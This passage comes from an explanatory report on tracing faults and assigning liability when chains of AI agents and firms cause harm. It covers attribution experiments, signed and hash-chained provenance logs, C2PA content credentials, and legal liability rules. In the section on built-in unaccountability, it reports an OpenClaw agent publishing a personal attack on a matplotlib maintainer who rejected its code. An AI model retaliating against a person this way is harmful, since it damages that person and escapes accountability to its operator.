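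Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a chain like this to see whether another AI model could work out where a fault had entered. The six steps were certifying raw material, manufacturing, inspecting, shipping, receiving the goods at a warehouse, and receiving them at a shop. A different agent handled each step and filed a report, in which it could raise an alarm and name the step it suspected. The agents could not read each other's reports.

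Arslan generated 480 cases and put one fault in each, either a figure that contradicted the rest of the paperwork or a missing record. Arslan divided the faults evenly among the first five steps, with 96 at each, so an auditor that always blamed the same step would be right 20% of the time. Each case also had a matching version with no fault.

The experiment's original purpose was to test whether agents raise fewer alarms when they share responsibility, and whether this gets worse as more firms take part. The chain always had six steps, owned by one, three or six firms. The instructions covered either responsibility for flagging problems or, as a comparison, documentation, and described these duties as either individual or shared. This made 12 versions (3 × 2 × 2). Each case and its twin ran five times in every version, which is 57,600 runs and, with six agents per run, 345,600 requests.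 Arslan ran the full set with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents, then repeated it with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Arslan counted an alarm from any of the six agents, and subtracted the alarm rate in clean runs from the rate in faulty runs to measure how well the agents told the two apart. The prediction failed, as the estimated effect was about plus one percentage point for one model and minus one for the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

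The auditor, a mid-sized model called Qwen3-30B, named the right step 63.9% of the time when it read the raw paperwork from the GPT runs, but only 26.0% of the time when it read the agents' reports on the same runs. With the Claude agents, it was right about 63% of the time from either source.

The GPT agents' suspicions were much less accurate. When a record was missing, they blamed the first step 95% of the time. In 95% of runs, the auditor chose a step that some agent had named. In the 5,875 GPT runs where no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the paperwork.

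Arslan then deleted one clause from the reports, "Suspected origin: step N", and left everything else in place.

| Agents | Their suspicion | Auditor correct with the clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

So deleting the clause makes the auditor more accurate when the agents are wrong but less accurate when they are right. From these figures, it raises overall accuracy if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The Claude agents were wrong in about 27% of the runs compared, which is close to that threshold, so the auditor's overall accuracy hardly changed.

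More capable auditors had the same weakness. Removing the clause improved both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by between 8.5 and 39 points when the agents were wrong. In a second simulation, of firms that build and test software together, the gain was 48 points for one set of agents and 61 for the other, with no clear loss when the agents were right. Arslan fixed the plans for these later tests before collecting their data, but the original test of the clause was exploratory.

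In another test, Arslan used runs with no fault and told the auditor that there might be none. In 7,996 runs where no agent raised an alarm, the auditor accused nobody. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT runs and 62.6% of the Claude runs. Arslan concludes that the auditor mostly relays what the agents report instead of checking it.

There is good evidence that the auditor accepts false alarms, though only 281 of the Claude runs involved one. The finding of zero accusations is weaker evidence, because silence was the right answer in all 7,996 runs. It shows that the auditor doesn't invent accusations, but not that it would miss a real fault that no agent had reported. The chain was also synthetic, and its agents were small, cheap models. Other models might do worse. Arslan screened seven more cheap models, and three of them raised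 no alarm in 300 attempts.

A firm could still act on the result fairly easily by putting observations and suspicions in separate fields and giving an auditor only the observations at first. Otherwise the auditor's agreement may be no better evidence than the DHS report that repeated the Illinois water pump story.

### Blaming the one who erred or the one who should have noticed

An earlier experiment needed no auditor because it used questions with known answers. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, gave 673 multiple-choice questions to chains of three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with access to that answer, and a critic reviewed the result and gave the final answer. When the final answer was wrong, Barrak assigned blame by a fixed rule.

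| Planner | Executor | Critic | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |

Barrak counted a repair when a model corrected the previous model's wrong answer, and a harm when it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet had the highest repair rate as executor, 10.01%, with a harm rate of 0.25%. As critic, it repaired 3.04% and harmed 1.90%. GPT-4o was the most active critic, repairing 5.20% and harming 0.89%. As executor, it repaired 2.28% and harmed 1.33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little in either role. It repaired 1.27% as executor and 2.66% as critic, and harmed 0.25% in both.

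The models are hard to rank by these rates because they didn't all check the same answers. GPT-4o was the weakest planner, with an error rate of 40% on one set of exam questions. Claude followed GPT-4o as executor in one of Claude's three chains, but Gemini never did, so Gemini may have had fewer mistakes to repair.

Structured handoffs greatly improved some chains. A chain of three copies of Claude went from 61% to 98% on programming questions. But Gemini alone scored 99% on the same questions, and the structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model. The blame rule also requires a known right answer, which a firm usually doesn't have while its agents are working. Barrak suggests substitutes such as software tests.

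The last row of the rule is debatable because it puts the blame on the planner when all three models are wrong, even though the critic's whole job was to catch mistakes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule, under which a later agent is to blame for missing the error if it had the task of checking and could still have saved the result.

Suppose the shop ordered the right brackets and the manufacturer's agent misread the order. Under Barrak's rule the manufacturer would be at fault, and under Chen and colleagues' rule the inspection company would be, though both rules would describe the events correctly. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, another 2026 paper, looks for a step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Its definition allows several steps to qualify, and here both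 the manufacturer's and the inspection company's would. The method in *ASCon* (2026) can name several faulty agents instead of just one. That seems better suited to disputes between firms, since the manufacturer and the inspector may both have broken their contracts.

### How often newer methods find the fault

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with a full record of what each agent had received and produced. With the full record, an AI investigator identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it identified the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. With the full record and the ability to rerun the system from a suspected step, it identified the right step 33% of the time. The human experts who labelled the failures sometimes disagreed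 at first, particularly about the step.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October. The best found the step that caused the failure in 52% of short records, which averaged nine steps, and 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. The models were better at identifying the agent responsible, with top scores of 67% on short records and 82% on long ones. A lawyer choosing which firm to sue needs to know the agent more than the step, but even the 82% score would mean blaming the wrong agent almost a fifth of the time.

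These methods will probably improve. Zheng and colleagues found that small models' internal activity often indicated the failing step even when their answers didn't. For one Qwen model, a simple program that read this activity found the step in 48% of short records, compared with 14% for the best way of asking the model. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a much lighter program that beat methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

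All of these tests assumed that the investigator had one continuous record. Four firms that keep separate private logs have no such record unless they agree on what to pass along.

### What a handoff record contains

In the port case, the analyst's email contained a name and the word "threat". A record attached to the flag could have had six fields.

| Field | What the port authority would have read |
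|---|---|
| Source | One public post, with its address and date |
| System | The vendor's threat model, with its version number |
| Operator | The analyst, and the fusion center that employs her |
| Caveat | Possible match, 0.62, confirm identity |
| Permitted use | Analyst review only |
| Deletion date | 90 days from the flag, unless someone confirms it |

The port authority could have ignored all this, but not later claimed that it didn't know.

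If every firm invented its own fields, computers could not easily join the records together. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary called PROV in 2013. It has three basic terms:

- An *entity* is a thing, such as the post, the flag or the email.
- An *activity* uses entities or produces them, as scoring the post produced the flag.
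- An *agent* is whoever or whatever bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word covers much more than AI agents.

Links between entities, activities and agents record that an activity used an entity, that an activity produced an entity, or that one agent acted on behalf of another. The last kind of link connects an analyst to her center, and an AI agent to the firm that runs it.

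W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) works through an example in which a blogger, Betty, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The newspaper's record leads her to the chart, and the record from the chart company, Chart Generators Inc., shows that Derek, who worked for the company, grouped a government dataset by region and then drew the chart. Betty can compare the dataset with the grouped figures to see whether the mistake came from the government or from Derek's company. She can follow the records across different organisations because they use the same vocabulary.

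*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to the work of AI agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says the original PROV vocabulary has no link for stating that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. A PROV record could state that the analyst's email came from the flag, but not that the word "threat" claimed more than a score of 0.62 supported.

### Signatures and chained logs

Anyone could edit a plain handoff record in transit. A *digital signature* lets the recipient detect such changes. The sender calculates a hash of the record, also called a *digest*, and signs it with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has removed the caveat, the digest changes and the check fails. But an analyst who retypes a name into an email sends no signature, so signing helps only if recipients refuse to act on unsigned outputs.

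A signature also doesn't stop a firm from replacing one of its own old records and signing the new version. A *hash-chained log* makes this much harder, because each entry's digest depends on the digest before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_{i-1} is the previous digest, the two bars mean "joined to", and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same digest.

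A toy rule, far too weak for real use, shows the effect. It starts from 7, and for each new record it multiplies the previous digest by 37, adds the number in the record and keeps the last three digits. The bracket order gives 37 × 7 + 80 = 339, and the next entry gives 37 × 339 + 50 = 12,593, which shortens to 593. After the shelves collapse, someone at the manufacturer changes the bracket order in the first entry from 80 kilograms to 50.

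| Entry | Original record | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order: brackets to hold 80 kg | 339 | 309 |
| 2 | Made: brackets that hold 50 kg | 593 | 483 |
| 3 | Inspected: 12 brackets, all passed | 953 | 883 |

Anyone who recalculates the first digest gets 309, while the log still has 339. If the manufacturer corrects that digest too, the second one no longer matches. If it controls the whole log, it can replace all three digests and leave a consistent forgery. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original digest, 953, could detect the change. The firms should therefore exchange their latest digests at every handoff, so that no firm can rewrite the log alone.

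Even then, a digest can only show that somebody changed an entry, not restore the original. If DHS had chained its logs and stored the digests elsewhere, it could have shown which part of the logs the intruders tampered with in 2026, but the deleted entries would still have been lost.

Signed, chained records can prove whose key signed an entry, that nobody has changed it since, and which entry came first, but they can't prove that the entry is true. An inspection agent that never tested a bracket can still sign "all passed" with a valid signature. Even if the log is intact, someone may have left something out.

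### Content credentials

The most widely promoted system of signed provenance is for media files. The standard is published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a camera or program attaches a *manifest*, publicly called a *content credential*, to a photo, video, recording or document. The manifest contains statements about when and where the file originated, what edits people made and whether AI was used. It also includes a digest of the content and a signature.

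A screenshot doesn't carry these credentials, and most upload systems strip them out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing credential therefore proves nothing about a picture. C2PA recommends adding an invisible watermark, or storing a fingerprint of the picture, so that software can find an online copy of the manifest. It also acknowledges that provenance alone can't establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

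Companies have been quicker to adopt the C2PA standard than to use it. Leica sold the first consumer camera that supported it in 2023. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

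In November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* checked 7,350 pictures on the sites of 477 news publishers and found that only about 40 (0.54%) had a C2PA manifest. That was more than in July, when IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* counted 15 in 6,845. Two of the 15 failed validation because one file had changed after signing and the other's certificate had expired. These counts miss pictures that had credentials until a publisher's website removed them.

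Social media platforms also use the metadata to label AI content. In March 2026 the news site Indicator posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Platforms missed some content partly because companies marked their files in different ways. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's own AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The IPTC explains that these three platforms did not check the metadata field Meta had used.

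Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found more serious problems in a security analysis of the standard:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without the checking software noticing.
- The standard doesn't require software to check whether a manufacturer has revoked a certificate. After a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the certificate. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool called it invalid.
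- A file can have unprotected parts. The researchers changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location.
- Certificates expire. A picture from an Arizona election office passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The researchers support the idea but advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence yet. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026, but the researchers say the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. The expiry problem matters most for disputes between institutions, which often begin long after a handoff.

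### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

Provenance records can also expose people. The human rights group WITNESS describes a documentary filmmaker who gives her name when she installs C2PA-enabled software and later sends reporters secret footage of corporate wrongdoing. Masnick explains that the file's credentials might reveal who she is. She could strip them from the file before sending it, but the crane operator can't remove his name from a log.

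A chained log makes every deletion visible, which is a problem when the law requires one. If the fusion center erased the crane operator's entry, nobody could recalculate the entry's digest, and an auditor might not be able to tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. The center can't just edit the entry either, and if it adds a later entry withdrawing the flag, the accusation stays in the log.

The usual answer is to store the data separately and put only a digest of it in the log. When the deletion date arrives, the center erases the data and records the deletion. The digest stays in the log, so the chain still passes its checks. An auditor can see that a flag existed, who handled it and when the center deleted it, but not whom it named.

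Someone may be able to work out the name from a plain digest. Suppose the port has 20,000 workers and the center's flags all have the same wording. Anyone with the staff list could use a computer to calculate the digests of all 20,000 possible flags in less than a second and see which one matched. To prevent this, the center can add a long random number, called a *salt*, to each record before hashing it. With a 128-bit salt, a guesser would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 numbers for every name. The center keeps the salt with the data and destroys both together.

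This may not satisfy every privacy law. Under the GDPR, a digest that someone can still link to a person may itself count as personal data. Destroying the salt makes that link very hard to recover, but the rest of the entry could still identify him if, for example, it recorded his employer and the time of the flag.

If the center destroys the salt on schedule but the port authority keeps its copy of the flag, nobody, including the crane operator's lawyer, can check that copy against the log to see whether it is genuine. The center should wait until the port authority confirms that it has deleted the flag and the time for a complaint has run out. Waiting means holding an accusation against an innocent man for longer, so the center should keep it in a sealed archive until then, like the one DHS could have used for its cancelled drafts.

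## Proposals for dividing liability along a chain

An intact log can show that an analyst dropped a caveat, but it can't determine who should pay for the result. Suppose a private security company runs a vendor's threat software, which wrongly flags a trucking firm. The company sends the flag to a public port authority without the caveat. The port authority bars the firm's trucks without checking, and the firm loses $1,000,000 in business. A fair judge would put 20% of the fault on the vendor, 30% on the security company and 50% on the port authority. But the port authority is legally immune, so the firm can't sue it for damages.

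Economists usually start from Steven Shavell's work on accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises it as saying that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, a party with nothing to lose will tend to do too little. Here the port authority has nothing to lose, although it could have prevented the loss with one phone call.

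### Liability on the institution that acts

There are good reasons to hold the institution that acts on an output liable for the harm. The port authority decided to bar the trucks, knew roughly what a ban would cost and could have waited a day. The trucking firm also knows who barred it, even if it has never heard of the vendor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* accepts that regulators must treat the user of an AI system as the main responsible party, because the user governs the service in which the system operates. Angela Lipps likewise sued the city and the detective who acted on the face match.

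The same paper objects to placing all the risk on users, who would then be liable for dangers they cannot understand or control. A port authority can check a trucking firm's identity but can't find a flaw in the model's training. It could refuse to act on outputs it cannot check, or buy only from vendors that explain their systems. A large bank could realistically do this, but Brown (2023) warned in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that smaller firms dealing directly with customers may lack the power, access or capability to address every risk.

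A rule based on carelessness can also discourage users from looking for problems, because close monitoring creates evidence that they knew about a fault. *Strict liability*, which applies without proof of carelessness, removes the advantage of pleading ignorance. But it would make a careful user pay for a flaw that the vendor had hidden, unless the user could recover the money from the vendor.

### Liability on the vendor or originator

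A vendor can fix a fault once for all its customers, whereas a hundred port authorities would each have to guard against it. The EU's Product Liability Directive is based on similar reasoning for some injuries caused by defective software.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that a model's maker shares responsibility for a kind of harm if it should have foreseen that some outputs would cause it. Vendors may reply that nobody can predict what a model will produce. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker doesn't choose how a particular throw lands but does choose the sides and how to weight them. The comparison works well, but Hilbert overstates how far the courts have gone, describing Workday as already liable for its hiring software when the court had only let claims against it proceed.

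Vendor liability fits poorly when somebody misuses output that was accurate or properly labelled as doubtful. If the vendor always paid, the port authority would have even less reason to phone. Hilbert would move responsibility towards a user who ignored a clear warning, but the port authority never received one. The security company is therefore a better target for liability than the vendor, because it had the warning and did not pass it on.

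*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and suggests that whoever controls a layer should be liable for failures in it. A document naming the customer as the system's owner would not, by itself, make the customer responsible for layers it can't control, so a vendor couldn't sign away responsibility for its own model. The rule gives less guidance when two components work properly alone and fail only in combination.

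### Shares by contribution, knowledge and control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. Given the accountability horizon, placing all the responsibility on one party would not reflect what each could have known or done. In the trucking case, the vendor supplied the false flag and knew its error rate. The security company knew the flag was doubtful. The port authority controlled the gate and could most easily have prevented the loss.

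The paper proposes these criteria for regulation and doesn't derive a formula for damages from them. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal to regulate AI suppliers more closely would not obviously benefit the company.

The criteria can conflict, and nobody has said how to weigh control against knowledge. One judge might divide the fault 20/30/50 and another 40/30/30, which would move $200,000 from the port authority's share to the vendor's. Courts can reply that they have long divided fault between careless drivers without a formula. A more serious problem is that counting only actual knowledge would reward a vendor for not testing its product. Hilbert's version avoids this by also counting what each party should have known.

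Juries may also misjudge the shares of fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes "blame leakage" from a generative AI system to the person using it. If jurors shifted ten percentage points of fault from the vendor to the immune port authority, and each party owed only its own share, the trucking firm would lose another $100,000.

Some researchers would rather not divide responsibility so finely. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) argue that those involved in AI-assisted medical decisions should answer for them jointly, partly to avoid scapegoating. This could encourage a hospital and its supplier to investigate a mistake together, but each might also wait for the other to begin, so someone would still have to be assigned to start the investigation.

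### Joint and several liability

If each party pays only its own share, the trucking firm recovers $200,000 from the vendor and $300,000 from the security company, and bears the remaining $500,000.

Under joint and several liability, it can recover the whole $1,000,000 from either company. The company that pays can then claim a contribution from the other, but not from the port authority. They divide the loss in proportion to their fault, 20 to 30:

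- The vendor bears 20/50 of $1,000,000, or $400,000.
- The security company bears 30/50 of $1,000,000, or $600,000.

The vendor and the security company each pay twice their share, which is unfair to both. But somebody has to bear the port authority's half, and it seems better to put it on two careless companies than on the trucking firm, which did nothing wrong. If the firm bore that half, it would lose more than either company.

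The argument weakens as a defendant's fault shrinks. If the security company were bankrupt, the vendor would owe the whole $1 million for 20% of the fault, and a rich vendor with 1% of the fault could owe the same amount. Some US states impose joint liability only on parties above a certain share of fault. With a threshold of 25%, the vendor would owe $200,000 and the security company could owe the remaining $800,000, so the threshold would protect the vendor at the security company's expense. It would be fairer for the government that granted the immunity to pay the missing $500,000 from public funds.

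*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users of generative AI. It notes that Nevada and Oregon generally make negligent parties pay only their own shares but keep joint and several liability for certain environmental harms. Its results from mock jurors suggest that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault by an innocent AI company just to get the victim paid, which is a common fear about defendants with deep pockets. However, mock jurors know that no real victim will go unpaid. The paper accepts that the rule could slow the deployment of AI but argues that the extra safety justifies the delay.

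The liability rule also affects who has a reason to check identities. Suppose one flag in 1,000 causes a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is $1,000 per flag. The security company could confirm each identity for $400 and prevent nearly all these losses. If it pays only its own share, its expected liability is $300 per flag, so checking costs the company more than it saves. Under joint and several liability, if the port authority is immune, the company's expected liability rises to $600 per flag, which gives it a financial reason to check.

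The port authority could make the same check with a $50 phone call but would save nothing by doing so. Joint liability is therefore an expensive way to prevent the loss, unless the security company finds a cheaper one. The company could refuse to send flags unless the port authority promises to phone first, or it could pay for the calls. The rule would give the company a reason to care what happens after it sends a flag, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act does for resellers by making them name the final user.

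### Making each party prove its share

The trucking firm may be unable to prove anything about the vendor's share, because the vendor holds the log. Hilbert suggests borrowing from the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites in the United States. Hilbert says this law makes each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. The law is often harsher than that, because courts can charge one polluter for the whole cleanup unless it proves that the harm can reasonably be divided.

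Suppose a court applied that harsher version to the trucking case. The security company has kept its records and proves that its share is 30%, so it pays $300,000. The vendor has deleted its log and can't prove its share, so it has to pay the remaining $700,000. With the log, it could have limited its bill to $200,000. That $500,000 difference gives the vendor a much stronger reason to keep its log than a retention policy does.

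However, if both companies prove their shares, the trucking firm again recovers only $500,000, so lawmakers would still have to decide who covers an immune party's half. A small company that lost its records in a fire would also pay for other people's carelessness. Responsibility for a decision is also harder to measure than waste at a polluted site, where an engineer can estimate how many barrels each factory dumped. Nobody can measure how much of a ban came from a false flag and how much from a missing caveat. Hilbert accepts that joint and several liability should apply when contributions cannot be separated, so the two schemes would produce the same result in many AI cases.

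Hilbert also mentions two ways to pay victims from a common pool. The United States taxes each dose of vaccine to compensate people for injuries, and nuclear operators must contribute to shared insurance. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund could have paid the trucking firm without a long argument about shares of liability. But it would not have helped the firm learn why the software flagged it, and a flat levy would charge careless and careful vendors the same amount. Hilbert regards pools as an addition to liability for fault, which seems the right role for them.

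### Contracts and insurance

Companies can also divide the risk themselves. A vendor might promise to pay for errors in its model if the security company promises to pass on every caveat. The companies know their own costs better than a court does. An insurer can also charge less to a customer that confirms identities before acting.

Regulators can strengthen such contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, requires firms that outsource services to make sure their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator, and give auditors access to data and premises. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suppliers responded by offering terms designed for financial firms. The paper argues that AI suppliers are likely to resist making similar promises about autonomous agents, because the main risk is behaviour that neither side can predict.

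Contracts do little for someone who hasn't signed one. The trucking firm has no contract with the vendor, and a clause between the two companies can't reduce the trucking firm's claim. It only changes which company bears the cost afterwards. The stronger company may push that cost onto the weaker one, which may be unable to pay. Insurance helps when a company can't pay, but a liability policy normally pays only if the policyholder is liable, so it would not cover the port authority's half.

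| Rule | Vendor bears | Security company bears | Trucking firm recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the institution that acted is liable | $0 | $0 | $0, because the port authority is immune |
| Only the vendor is liable | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Each party owes its own share | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each must prove its share, and only the security company can | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
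| Joint and several liability, with a contract making the security company cover the vendor | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

### Why public agencies are different

If the port authority were a private company, the trucking firm could recover the full amount under most of these rules, provided everyone could pay. US law treats public bodies and their staff differently in three main ways.

- **Sovereign immunity** prevents people from suing the federal government or a state for damages without its consent. Congress and the states have consented to many kinds of claim, but with exceptions and often with limits on the amount.
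- **Municipal liability** is narrower than an employer's ordinary liability. Cities do not share the states' immunity in federal civil rights cases. But under *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1978, a city pays only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Employing the person who did wrong is not enough. A failure to train staff can count as a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need, which is hard to prove.
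- **Qualified immunity** protects individual officials from damages in civil rights cases unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. Courts usually look for a previous case with similar facts, and few such cases yet exist for AI outputs.

Together, these rules might lead a court to excuse an analyst because no earlier case dealt with a threat score, and her city because no policy required her to rely on it. A private vendor usually lacks these protections, so it may be the only party left to sue even if it was the least at fault.

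Immunity has a serious justification. An analyst who could lose her house over an honest mistake might hesitate to pass on a true warning, and taxpayers end up paying when agencies lose in court. But the fear of personal ruin justifies protecting the analyst, not the institution that employs her, because a city could compensate the trucking firm without charging her anything.

Even without immunity, damages would probably influence agencies less than firms. A company that keeps losing lawsuits becomes less profitable and may lose customers, while a port authority has no nearby competitor and can ask for a larger budget. Court orders matter more for agencies, because a judge can often order officials to change their future conduct even when the agency is immune from damages. The trucking firm might regain its access through such an order, but it would not recover the million dollars.

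### California's AB 316

None of these rules works if a defendant can blame the software itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents this by barring defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

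Defendants outside California had already tried to avoid liability by blaming their automated systems. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot, which had wrongly promised a passenger a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The Dutch tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate when an automated system marked benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch privacy regulator rejected that argument too. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for California's senators, found no defendant anywhere who had succeeded with such a defence.

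The statute therefore changes less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) stressed that the bill would neither change the basis of liability nor impose strict liability. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, which senators amended in September 2025, addresses this concern by letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

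Under AB 316, the vendor in the trucking case could no longer argue that its model had acted alone. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the false flag and that the port authority was mostly to blame. The shares would stay at 20, 30 and 50%. The hard case is an AI agent that does something its developer and user could not reasonably have foreseen. The Assembly committee thought the bill could matter most there, but defendants may be able to make much of the same defence by arguing that the agent's action was unforeseeable.

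The law applies to public bodies that use AI, as Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *AB 316* (2025), a law firm's note to public agencies, warns. The Senate analysis forecast more claims against agencies and perhaps higher insurance costs. But the law removes one defence and does not waive immunity, so it would not help the trucking firm recover the port authority's half.

No court appears to have applied AB 316 in a reported ruling as of early December 2026. California's case against the OpenAI Foundation raises wider questions about who is responsible for AI models and agents, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, and may produce some guidance.

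### Is some unaccountability built in?

The six designs all assume that there is someone to sue. For some arrangements, Nguyen and colleagues deny this.

The researchers searched a database for papers on AI or algorithms that used words such as "unaccountable", and narrowed 472 results to 14. After following citations and reading the candidates in full, they had 15. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project, 13 with technical specialists, seven with legal specialists and seven with people who studied AI's social side. One researcher coded every transcript, and the group settled disagreements in meetings. They produced a list of 20 conditions, each with a diagnostic question, such as whether it is clear which organisation is accountable when several are involved.

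Nguyen and colleagues tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a humanlike identity online, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The software's licence disclaims all liability. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions.

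This case is an example of one that these liability rules can't reach. While the operator was unknown, the maintainer could not have sued him under any rule that required finding him. Even a rule that made someone else pay would not have explained why the agent wrote the attack.

The general claim is weaker because it covers only arrangements that stay as they are. Nguyen and colleagues count new liability rules as a change, so the claim is close to true by definition. They also concede that most of their conditions can in principle be changed, and that the law can hold people liable regardless of fault where an AI system cannot bear responsibility. One of their interviewees compared AI to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner.

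The score of 17 is also less conclusive than it sounds. Two of the questions are whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. The answers would be "no" for a hospital's scanning software too, on the paper's own view of AI, even if the hospital had signed a promise to pay for every mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one system and may have chosen an extreme one. Searching for papers that already used the word "unaccountable" was also likely to find authors who thought accountability was failing.

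Liability rules have two limits. Making an operator pay does not necessarily make a model's decision explicable, and a court can do neither if nobody can find the operator. Requiring people to register the agents they run could make those who comply easy to find, but it would do little about someone determined to stay hidden.

### Do these rules change behaviour?

There is very little direct evidence about AI. The Senate analysis of AB 316 states that the threat of negligence claims motivates companies to test and monitor their systems, but includes no measurements. The mock-juror study is about how people assign fault, not how companies respond. No published study appears to have compared how often institutions check AI outputs under different liability rules.

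The FCA's outsourcing rules offer some indirect evidence, because suppliers changed their contracts after the regulator made their customers responsible for the service, though better contracts may not have reduced failures. The duty on platforms to assess their risks under Britain's online safety law has produced poorer results. In the first year, many platforms left out important information about governance and did not say clearly who was responsible for the assessment, according to a review by the regulator Ofcom cited in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

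Detroit's police and SafeRent both accepted new restrictions when they settled individual lawsuits, and it would be useful to know whether wrongful arrests and refusals then fell. Nguyen and colleagues cite their own research on developers to argue that heavy sanctions can discourage people from voluntarily accepting accountability, while rewards encourage it.

When everyone already knows which check is needed, requiring it may work better than adjusting liability. Hilbert points to the screening of US airline passengers, which became compulsory in 1973. Hijackings then fell from dozens a year to almost none. Other measures may have contributed, and a mistaken flag is harder to detect than a gun. But requiring the port authority to phone before barring anyone would cost $50 a flag, and the rule would apply whether or not the trucking firm could sue.

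Researchers could learn more by comparing similar agencies before and after a state changes its rules on immunity or shared fault, and counting how often staff confirm an output before acting on it. AB 316 would be a poor test because nobody was known to have won a case using the defence it abolished.
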